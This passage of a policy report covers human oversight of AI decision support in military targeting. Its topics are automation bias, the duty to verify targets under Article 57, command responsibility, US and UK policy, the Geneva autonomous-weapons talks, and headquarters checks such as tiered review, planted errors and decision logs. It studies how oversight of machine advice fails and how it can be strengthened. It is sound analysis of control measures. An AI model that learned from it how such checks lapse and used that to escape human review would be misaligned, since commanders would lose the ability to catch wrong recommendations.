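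Instructors have to decide whether to grade students on their results or their reasons. Suppose that the software recommends attacking a depot based on an old photograph. One student rejects the recommendation because she dislikes AI. Another rejects it because he has noticed the date. A third checks the date, but somebody has entered it wrongly, so the student accepts the recommendation. Grading by results would pass the first two students and fail the third, even though the second and third both reasoned well and the first will probably reject the next sound recommendation too.

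Military academies could use Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's "narrative audits", which turn a commander's reasoning into a record that others can examine. Students should have to explain why they accepted AI advice as well as why they rejected it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, commenting on the Polish study for Science Media Centre Spain, observes that a doctor may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Officers would learn the same lesson from a course in which they had to justify only their rejections. Students could also have a chatbot write their reasons, so some of the questioning should be oral.

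### What armies already do

Most of these measures are proposals by individual writers and not the policy of any army.

| Measure | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Manual check of computed firing data | Australian artillery | Current practice |
| Basic AI education for all cadets | West Point | Current practice |
| Guide that lists automation bias among the biases staffs should know | US Army | Published in 2025 |
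| An "AI officer" who supervises algorithmic decisions | Trials by Australia, Britain and the United States | Used in trials |
| Exercises with plausible but flawed advice | Australia | Proposed |
| Staff processes taught with and without AI | US Army staff education | Proposed |
| Narrative audits and practice in working without digital systems | Western military academies | Proposed |

The measures already in use mostly give officers information or assign someone to supervise. The planted errors and the grading of reasons, which would give officers practice in judging advice, have only been proposed. Medicine is slightly further ahead in one respect. Pedersen and colleagues note that the European society for endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely.

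In the Australian artillery, a computer calculates the firing data, and soldiers verify it independently by hand against maps and safety limits before the guns fire. The check is meant to prevent accidents, but it also keeps the manual skill in use on every mission. A staff could do something similar by working out one part of each machine-made plan by hand, such as the fuel needed or the time to cross a river. The choice between plans would be harder to check this way, because whether a crossing is worth its casualties is a judgement that can't be verified against a map.

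## What law and policy require of the commander

Australian gunners who check a computer's firing data by hand follow a drill that specifies exactly what to check. A commander who receives a target from a decision support system has much less guidance. The law requires her to verify the target but leaves her to judge how much checking is enough, and the best-known policies on military AI mainly concern weapons that attack without anyone's approval.

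### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but American military manuals also require commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

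How much the duty demands depends on the word "feasible". When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it took the word to mean practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them. The duty therefore demands far less of a Patriot crew than of a staff planning to hit a building next week.

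Article 57 makes no exception for advice from a machine. A target nomination from software is information, like a scout's report, and the planner still has to find out what the target is. The information reasonably available to her includes more than what is on her screen. For example, she can search for a school's public website even if no military database mentions the school.

Better software can make a commander's duty to check targets stricter. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting experts said that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Suppose, for illustration, that this check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed an hour to resolve each one. Five analysts could finish in ten hours. Without the tool, looking at every target might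 take 1,000 hours of analysts' time. A commander who had the tool could hardly claim that the check was not feasible.

It is harder to say how the law should treat haste, but it makes sense to give full weight to deadlines that the enemy imposes and much less to those the attacker chose. If a government orders 1,000 strikes by Saturday, its lawyers could argue that the deadline is one of the circumstances that make checking impractical. Accepting that argument would let a state reduce its own legal duty by choosing an earlier date, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. A commander who did not set the date is still in a difficult position, though she can ask to strike fewer targets at first. Article 57 also binds any superiors who planned or decided on the attacks.

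### Command responsibility without a crime

A failure to verify a target can break the law without being a crime. The state is responsible for the breach, but a court that wants to punish a person has to find more than a mistake. This is also why command responsibility fits machine advice badly. The doctrine developed from cases in which soldiers committed atrocities and their commander failed to stop them. Its best-known modern version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. To convict a military commander under it, prosecutors must prove that:

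1. she had effective command or authority, and control, over the forces involved;
2. those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
3. she knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances;
4. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation;
5. the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

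Suppose an AI system identifies a warehouse as a rocket store and recommends striking it. An analyst sees nothing wrong, a lawyer clears the strike and the commander approves it. The building turns out to be a grain market, and 30 people die. A prosecution of the commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute would fail because none of her subordinates committed a crime. The software cannot have committed one, since the court can try only people. The analyst and the lawyer made an honest mistake, and the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them. The "should have known" standard lowers the level of knowledge that prosecutors must prove against the commander, but it does not turn her subordinates' mistake into a crime. She would therefore fall outside Article 28 even if she had run her headquarters very carelessly.

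In the Australian defence journal The Forge, Nicholas Carroll applies the philosophers' term "responsibility gap" to AI in war. The term describes cases in which something morally serious happens and nobody seems accountable. In his example, an operator under time pressure trusts a system's high confidence and authorises a strike on a wrongly identified building. Carroll asks whether the operator, the developers or the commander is at fault, or whether none of them is.

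The legal gap narrows if people knew that their checks were poor. In the Galić case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. This distinction is why it matters that the UN mission on Minab described the failure to verify the school as "beyond negligence". The Rome Statute is stricter and normally requires intent and knowledge. Suppose analysts approve names after checking only that each person is a man, although they know that many of the names are wrong. A court that accepts recklessness might call this a crime, and their commander could be liable if she knew and did nothing. If she had ordered the short checks herself, prosecutors would not need Article 28, because the statute covers ordering a crime separately.

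Few of the officers in this report are likely to face the International Criminal Court. The United States, Israel and India have not joined it, although it claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine has joined. The officers' own armed forces are more likely to hold them to account, and can discipline them or remove them from command without proving a war crime.

### Who takes the blame

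In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued that the human in a complex automated system may become a "moral crumple zone", like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Whether by accident or by intent, this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, which quotes the paper, adds that blaming the last human may be unfair if the system's designers did not allow for its speed and for people's tendency to trust it. Blaming that person may also leave the design faults uncorrected.

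The American accidents described earlier do not fit this account very well. As far as anyone knows, the people closest to the decisions in the Patriot, Vincennes and Minab cases received no formal punishment, and neither did the people who had set the defaults and deadlines, which is closer to a responsibility gap. Elish's concern may apply better when the blame comes from outside the officer's own service, for example from a foreign court, a newspaper or a supplier defending its product.

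Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a gap in responsibility appears only because an institution chose to allow one, deliberately or through negligence, and not because of the technology itself. The danger is that commanders will use a machine's output as "moral insulation" between themselves and the killing. He points out that people under stress have always been hard to examine afterwards, because they act on fear and imperfect memory, whereas software can record the information it used and the options it ruled out. Filler claims only that this record gives investigators the evidence to hold a commander to account, not that it amounts to accountability.

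Filler also rejects the excuse that the system was too complex for the commander to understand. Humanitarian law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. Filler argues that if nobody can reliably understand a system in a particular setting, nobody may lawfully use it there, and the commander is at fault for having used it. He compares the commander to a ship's captain whom the navy removes from command because her crew caused a collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin at the time.

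How demanding this is depends on what it means to understand a system. Filler sometimes asks only that a commander know when it is reliable and how it tends to fail, which a force could teach her in an afternoon if it had tested the system properly. Elsewhere he wants her to know how and why the system produced a recommendation, which even the people who built a large neural network may be unable to explain. The law does not seem to require this, since a commander may rely on an experienced scout who cannot explain how he recognises a tank. If it did, armed forces would have to give up some systems that reduce civilian deaths. Filler himself says that refusing a more precise AI option can make a commander responsible for avoidable harm.

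Records could also make Elish's problem worse. A log might show that an officer closed a warning after eight seconds. If it omits the 600 warnings she received that week and her superiors' refusal to give her more time, it will mostly be evidence against her. Filler partly meets this objection by asking for records that trace accepted risks, design compromises and operational shortcuts to identifiable people. He divides responsibility among developers, operators, commanders and states. He and Elish could agree on a good deal if such records were kept.

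They would probably still disagree about an officer who was ordered to use a system she could not examine. Filler writes that "unexamined ignorance" of a system disqualifies the person who authorises it. That seems fair to a general who can delay a system until she has seen the test results, but it is harsh on a captain at a console, whose superiors chose the system and decided how much training she would get.

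### Shinghal's dilemma

At a conference in New Delhi covered by The New Indian Express, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army, described a commander whose AI system detects a target and recommends a strike within seconds. If the commander does not act on the recommendation, he "may lose the opportunity and may be questioned about it later". If he acts and the system is wrong, Shinghal asked, "where is the moral buffer?" Shinghal answered that AI cannot provide one and that the commander remains morally responsible.

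Blame for attacking and blame for holding fire come from different sources. The law of war restricts attacks but does not oblige a commander to hit every lawful target, so blame for holding fire comes mostly from superiors, or from soldiers who later come under fire from a launcher the commander could have destroyed. An armed force does not need a new treaty to change how it treats officers who hold fire.

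A simple calculation shows how blame can distort the decision. Let p be the probability that a recommended target is genuine, W the harm done by striking a wrong target and M the harm done by missing a genuine one. Striking does less expected harm than holding fire if:

(1 − p) × W < p × M, or p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the commander should strike only when p, the probability that the target is a valid one, is above 90%. If she thinks mainly of her career, she will weigh blame instead of harm. Expecting the same blame for either mistake, she would strike whenever p is above 50%, and so would approve a target with a 40% chance of being a farmhouse. Her threshold falls further if "the system recommended it" counts as an excuse for a wrong strike. But if wrong strikes cause scandals and nobody notices missed targets, she may become too cautious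 and hold fire even when p is 95%.

Shinghal wants the law to specify which decisions a force may delegate to AI. He also says commanders need awareness of the situation, enough time, and the ability to override or abort. In his example, a sensor detects movement and the system treats it as enemy troops, because only troops are supposed to be there. The system has no information about a civilian evacuation in the same area. The commander pauses and asks, "What does the system not know?" Any officer can ask this question, although Shinghal also thinks commanders must become "technocrats".

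His conditions would reduce the risk of a wrong strike, but they do not change what happens to an officer who holds fire. A force could tell its commanders that it will not penalise them for rejecting AI advice if they gave a specific reason at the time and that reason was sensible on the evidence they had. To avoid encouraging too much caution, it would have to give the same protection to commanders who approve AI advice for good reasons.

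### Policies for weapons and policies for advice

Four policies come up most often in discussions of human control over military AI. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. JSP 936, which the British Ministry of Defence published in 2024, sets out how ministry staff should make AI dependable. The fourth, on autonomous weapons, is still under discussion at UN talks in Geneva.

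| Policy | Does it cover decision support? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Apparently only within a weapon system | Pentagon officials |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Each state checks itself |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Officials within the Ministry of Defence |
| UN talks | Not on the usual definition of an autonomous weapon | Nobody, as there are no rules yet |

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule governs what the design allows, so an operator who approves everything after a glance could still be using a compliant weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's gun that shoots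 down missiles needs less human involvement than a drone that hunts people, but an inspector cannot easily show that a headquarters fell short of "appropriate".

The directive covers functions within a weapon that pick out or rank targets for its operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven appears to fall outside the directive because it produces target lists that people approve before other people launch missiles. The Pentagon could therefore comply fully with its best-known policy on military AI and still have no rule about how long anyone must look at a Maven recommendation.

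In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli criticises the directive for stating a requirement without a mechanism to meet it. If a system acts by default while a person watches, it may finish before she can intervene. He proposes a control outside the AI that would hold a dangerous action for a limited time and abort it unless a person approved. This could work well for many autonomous weapons, though aborting by default is dangerous when a missile is approaching. The control would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because a commander approved that strike.

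American guidance on machine advice appears in the doctrine for joint targeting, which the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg's reporters read the document, which is unclassified but unpublished. According to NDTV, it tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing and for following the law of war. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The guidance covers decision support, but outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone follows it because they cannot read it.

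The same doctrine suggests that AI could corroborate a target by comparing data from several platforms. That would help satisfy the duty to verify only if the platforms had observed the target independently, rather than all copying the same old database entry.

The Political Declaration explicitly covers decision support systems. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgements that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This is a good short description of what a sceptical officer needs, but it omits the opposite error of rejecting sound advice. The Declaration sets no test and no outside body inspects the training, so a state could claim to comply after giving its officers an hour-long slide presentation.

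JSP 936 also applies beyond weapons and goes into more detail. Staff must assess a system's ethical risks, and the people responsible for it must understand it well enough for their role. The main parts of the ministry appoint senior officers to oversee responsible use. Unlike the declaration, JSP 936 gives named people the job of checking. But these officers work for the organisation that wants the system, so they lack the independence that auditors must have. They are also better placed to examine a system before it enters service than to notice that a tired staff has stopped reading the evidence during a war.

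### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

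The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a higher figure of 163 states, but that counts votes for an October UN resolution calling for negotiations, which is a weaker commitment than pressing for binding rules soon.

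*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the experts in the talks had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. Filler notes that China has also told the convention's members that responsibility for military AI must stay with humans. States find it easier to agree on this principle than on rules that would limit what they can build.

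Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little for the commander who receives machine advice. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. People who choose a target from a recommended list and then launch a missile at it have intervened, so the definition excludes this case. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares argues in *The Autonomous Conductor?* that much of the policy debate has concentrated on machines that decide by themselves, although decision support also influences commanders. The group adds that the United States and China appear disengaged from many efforts to govern military AI.

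The talks could still help indirectly. Campaigners want to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and a treaty that used this test would have to define meaningful control. If states agreed that it requires a certain understanding of the system and enough time to intervene, lawyers could ask the same of an officer approving a list. But it is unclear who would check. At this conference, procedural disputes prevented states from reviewing how well members follow the convention's existing rules.

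### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which aims to build an "AI-first" force. He argues that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is riskier for the United States than using imperfect systems. In June, President Trump wrote in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors developed AI with little regard for human oversight. The April targeting doctrine also warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

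These arguments combine adopting software quickly with making decisions quickly. A force can buy and install software quickly and still take a day to verify a building before bombing it. The case for quick adoption is fairly strong, since an army that spends ten years on procurement will go to war with obsolete tools, but there is much less reason to decide quickly unless the enemy sets the deadline.

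Quick adoption makes it harder to judge how sceptical to be of a model, because trust has to rest on a record. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Suppose a new model gives wrong advice 2% of the time, and a staff checks 50 of its recommendations against the facts in the first month. There is a 36% chance that the staff will find no errors. If another model arrives the next month, the staff has to start again, with little idea of how the new one fails. This makes it hard to meet Filler's standard that commanders should know a system's weaknesses before relying on it. The memorandum does order a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limits, but a general course may teach little about a model that arrived last month.

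Some senior officers are more cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* contrasts his remarks with Hegseth's view that the Pentagon should be free to use AI for any lawful military purpose. Bradley still expects AI to help identify targets, provided that operators remain confident that force will be used only where they intend.

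Strictly speaking, Hegseth and Bradley do not contradict each other, since a strike carried out without the verification that was feasible is not a lawful purpose. But Hegseth's test gives little guidance on how much verification a busy headquarters must do, and Bradley's depends on the operators' confidence. At Minab, people all along the chain were confident and wrong. Bradley's condition would work better if commanders also had to show what that confidence was based on.

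The administration has also acted against suppliers who set their own limits. National Herald reports that the Pentagon ended a $200 million contract with Anthropic after the company objected to some military uses of its Claude model, including fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has sued, alleging unlawful retaliation. Lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring read the June memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. There is a reasonable case for this policy, because a software company has no democratic mandate to decide how an army fights. But the policy also removes a possible outside check and leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance unless Congress or the courts intervene.

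### The Directive and Congress in 2026

Trump's memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the signing to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum requires the new version to respect the chain of command but does not mention human judgement, so it is uncertain whether the directive will keep its old phrase on the subject.

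In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the phrase into law, requiring the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive because the department would have to ensure that people use their judgement, not just that the design lets them. It would also protect the phrase from a future secretary, who could rewrite a directive but not a statute. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority.

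The committee also wants systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and to let operators intervene. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to a platform such as Maven, depending on how Congress defines its terms. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is narrower. It would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. That ban would not have prevented the strike on Minab either.

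Both chambers of Congress have proposed ways to collect information about failures. The Senate committee's repository would hold system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It should capture the false report about the Chinese ship, as long as someone classifies a chatbot's mistake as an AI incident. Minab is a harder case, because the supplier maintains that its software did not fail. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House bill's programme is broader and would cover AI-related problems in development, testing, purchase or operation. An officer's mistaken belief that a system checks its own data would fit more easily under this wording.

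The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, and by early December there was no sign of a final law. Even if the committee's text survives, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

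## Checks on machine advice inside a headquarters

A commander who wants her staff to question machine advice has to arrange it herself, because neither the law nor current policy specifies how long they should spend reviewing a recommendation. Balis and O'Neill think the organisation around a system is harder to get right than its data or reliability, and arguably matters more. They also doubt that closer human oversight of the technology would prevent misuse. Their evidence comes from published research and from interviews that ended in February 2022, before chatbots were common. But the strike on Minab fits their view, because the about three dozen people who handled that target all worked from the same old record.

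Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, also wants armies to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data, not just the software's accuracy. Most of the measures he and others propose change staff procedure or what the screen shows, and nearly all of them take extra time.

### Two hundred nominations in a day

Suppose a headquarters receives 200 target nominations in a day. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 50 staff hours, or five officers working ten hours each, while two-minute reviews would take under seven hours, which one officer could manage. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report on the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support staff used AI to do their work with 20 people. The same work had taken significantly more people in the Iraq War. Five full-time reviewers would be a quarter of a 20-person staff.

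The commander could instead require independent vetting above a set level of risk. For example, 40 of the 200 nominations might be high-risk because they are buildings, stand near homes or rest on records that nobody has verified for a year. Two officers would separately review each of these for 15 minutes, and the other 160 would get two minutes each. This would take about 25 hours of officers' time in total, half the time needed to give every nomination a single 15-minute review.

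Suppose, for example, that 20 nominations are wrong and 12 of those are high-risk. As in the earlier illustrative count, a careful review catches 80% of wrong nominations and rejects 10% of correct ones, while a light review catches 20% and rejects 2%. If two officers review a nomination, either can reject it.

| Review | Staff hours | Wrong high-risk targets approved | Wrong low-risk targets approved | Correct targets lost |
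|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes each | 6.7 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 15 minutes each | 50 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Tiered, one reviewer | 15.3 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Tiered, two reviewers for high risk | 25.3 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 8.4 |

Tiering with two reviewers lets through more mistakes in total than giving every nomination 15 minutes, but far fewer where a mistake is likely to kill civilians. It also loses less than half as many correct targets, because most nominations no longer go to a strict reviewer.

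The benefit depends on sorting the nominations correctly. If the sort puts three of the 12 wrong high-risk nominations in the light pile, the staff will approve 2.8 of the 12 instead of 0.5, which is worse than giving every nomination 15 minutes. Sorting by expected civilian harm would have put the Minab school in the light pile, since its record described a military building. Sorting by the date of the last verification would probably have put it in the careful pile. A staff should sort by facts that hold even if the record is wrong, such as the record's age or whether a public map shows a school at the site.

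The figures also depend on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists each examine the mammogram itself. A second targeting officer who reads only the first officer's summary adds very little protection against error.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where non-combatants are likely to die. The American rules at the time of Minab left target vetting optional, and a staff in a hurry will tend to skip optional checks.

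### Answering before the machine does

The reviewer can also write down what she thinks a site is, and how sure she is, before the software shows its answer. After their wargames, Wilcox and Metcalf recommended something similar for staffs. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, summarises research on reducing automation bias. In one-off decisions, committing to a judgement before seeing the advice worked more reliably than having the advice explained. Explanations can even make people accept wrong recommendations more often. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

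Forcing interventions do not always work. When 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This result is worrying for armies because using incomplete records to judge whether a stranger is dangerous resembles targeting more than most laboratory puzzles do.

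People also dislike being made to think this way. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the interventions that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also make people perform worse. Tired staff will work around a step they hate, so it seems sensible to reserve this one for high-risk cases.

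Hiding the system's label on a target nomination conceals very little, because the reviewer knows that the system proposed the site. The staff could remove this clue by mixing in sites that the system did not nominate. Adding ten of them to the 40 high-risk cases would take the two reviewers five more hours in total. Plans pose less of a problem, because a commander can write her own analysis and criteria before anyone opens the software, as American doctrine already expects her to do with a human staff.

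### Labels for source, age and doubt

A provenance label would show where a claim came from, when somebody last verified it, and whether AI produced or rewrote any part of it. Such a label could have helped the officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship. Labelling takes little work when the software already stores this information, but much more when a clerk has to reconstruct it from a database built in the 1980s.

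The Cipher Brief's review of Israel's 2023 intelligence failures recommends that assessments also include notes on known gaps and alternative interpretations. A note such as "no photograph since March" gives a commander more information than a confidence score, because she also learns what to ask for.

Pfaff proposes that the display show up-to-date information relevant to the decision, along with the limits of the system's knowledge, without overwhelming the user. He also suggests measuring how often a model receives data unlike anything in its training set. If a model trained to recognise vehicles in open desert now receives images of city streets, its old accuracy figure is a poor guide to its performance. A rising count of unfamiliar inputs would warn the staff of the problem before it led to a wrong strike.

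For warnings about anomalies, Pfaff suggests a standard measure called the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of real anomalies that trigger a warning):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a system gives 50 warnings, ten of them right, and misses ten other anomalies, its precision is 20%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is about 0.29. A system with 50% precision and 20% recall would get the same score. Faced with the same 20 anomalies, it would give eight warnings, four of them right, and miss 16 anomalies. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, but a commander should not if the missed anomalies could be schools. She would do better to look at the two figures separately and decide how many false warnings she will tolerate for each real one.

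*AI Watchdog* gives some reason to doubt that labels work by themselves, since more information about a questionable recommendation does not reliably reduce over-reliance. According to CNN's account of Minab, the platform marked old records, and senior officers approved them anyway. A label will do more if it triggers an action, such as sending any record older than a year to the pile for careful review, whatever its other features.

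### A person whose job is to object

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment that others wrote. According to Al Majalla, Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent office for this in 1974, on the recommendation of a committee that had investigated the failure to foresee Egypt's attack the year before. The office checks and contradicts assessments from other branches. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic saying that means roughly "the opposite turned out to be true".

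In the three weeks before 7 October 2023, the head of this office warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, says he sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and repeated the argument at two meetings, one attended by the head of military intelligence. The details come from a letter he wrote after the attack, in which he said the notes had been widely distributed, so the recipients could have contradicted him if he had invented them.

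The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli officials were so sure Hamas was deterred that they dismissed contrary data or reinterpreted it to fit. Officers may also have learned to discount a colleague whose job was to disagree. Suppose 5% of assessments are wrong. If the challenger objects to every assessment, one he objects to still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If he objects to 60% of wrong assessments and only 10% of sound ones, that chance rises to 24%. A challenger needs to be free to say that he agrees, because his objections become a formality if he must always object.

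Israel's experience does not show that the role is useless, because outsiders don't know how many mistaken assessments the office has corrected since 1974. The warnings of September 2023 were also fairly general. They predicted a confrontation, but The Jerusalem Post's sources say the main failure was not considering a mass invasion. Commanders who believed the warnings might still have prepared for rocket fire rather than an invasion.

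A challenger in a headquarters can make more specific requests, such as for the photograph, its date and the source that names the building, and the commander can require a written answer. At ten minutes each, the day's 40 high-risk nominations would take less than seven hours. Pfaff describes a method the challenger could use, in which staff list competing explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. In his example, a model detects armoured vehicles spread unusually far apart in a valley. They could be a feint or a guard for something valuable nearby, so the staff look for radio signals or supply lorries that would fit one explanation better than the other.

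Another of Pfaff's ideas could work against the challenger. He wants systems to have "cognitive resonance", a term he takes from two other researchers, who define it as how closely recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. He means that a system should fit the way people reason, which is sensible. But by that definition, a system would have scored very well with Israeli commanders in September 2023 by reporting that Hamas was deterred. Anyone who measures how far commander and machine agree should also measure separately whether either of them is right.

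### Planted errors

A headquarters rarely learns how often its reviewers accept bad advice or reject good advice, but it could estimate both rates by planting cases with known answers in the queue. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags, and display a message afterwards that the weapon was not real.

An officer outside the review team might add four false nominations a day, along with four odd-looking ones that other staff have already verified thoroughly. After ten days there would be 40 of each. If the reviewers caught 24 of the 40 false nominations, their true catch rate would probably lie between 45% and 75%. That range is wide, but it's enough to distinguish a careful review from one that approves almost everything. Reviewing the eight extra cases would take two hours a day at 15 minutes each, and preparing them would take additional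 time.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it closely. Four false nominations a day would give a reviewer something to find even if the system had made no mistakes of its own for weeks.

The software must stop a planted nomination from ever reaching a weapon, without relying on anyone to remember to do so. Reviewers may also start to assume that anything strange is a test, and treat a real anomaly with less urgency. The planner can also plant only the mistakes he has thought of. Before Minab, he might have planted blurred photographs and misread vehicles, when the real weakness was a clear record that was nine years out of date.

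### Logs, and the officer who refuses

Annett and Giordano want auditable decision logs. Mackiewicz also wants reports after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. A useful log entry would record what the system recommended, what evidence the officer opened, how long she took, what she decided and why.

Giving reasons for all 200 decisions would take more than three hours at one minute each, and most of the reasons would soon be just "concur". The commander could ask for reasons on the 40 high-risk cases and a random 20 of the others, which would take an hour. As in officer training, she should ask for reasons for acceptances as well as refusals.

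Logs of how often staff accept the system's advice are more informative when compared with how often they catch planted errors. If acceptances rise from 90% to 98% over a month and reviewers still catch the planted errors, the system has probably improved. If their catch rate has fallen sharply, the commander's staff are probably checking the advice less carefully.

These checks don't help if a junior officer thinks that refusing the machine's advice will end her career. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will follow AI recommendations without scrutiny as confidence in the systems grows, particularly when time is short. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, junior Israeli analysts and border sentries repeatedly raised the alarm before the attack of 7 October, and their superiors ignored them. The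 Cipher Brief blames a hierarchy that did not respect women and junior personnel and encouraged the suppression of dissent.

Protection from punishment would make people more willing to speak. American aviation has a partial precedent: pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. But the Israeli sentries and the head of the devil's-advocate office did speak, and their superiors were free to do nothing. Under a stronger rule, a reasoned refusal would stop the nomination until a more senior officer overruled it in writing.

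In the tiered example, reviewers would refuse about 21 nominations a day, 13 of them wrong and eight correct. At ten minutes each, these would take the senior officer three and a half hours. Some senior officers will clear the refusals without reading them, but a log would at least show if someone had cleared all 21 in four minutes.

Pfaff leaves open whether armies should hold commanders responsible for what they should have known or only for what they could know. Under the first standard, commanders may avoid systems they cannot fully understand. Under the second, people can use an opaque system to excuse their own failures. A log helps a little because it shows whether the commander ignored information on her screen or never had it, and the two cases deserve different treatment.

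### How much to delegate

Annett and Giordano's essays for the National Defense University include a model of human involvement at five levels of autonomy. As the machine does more, people have to use their judgement earlier.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Combines data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Interpret and validate the output |
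| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
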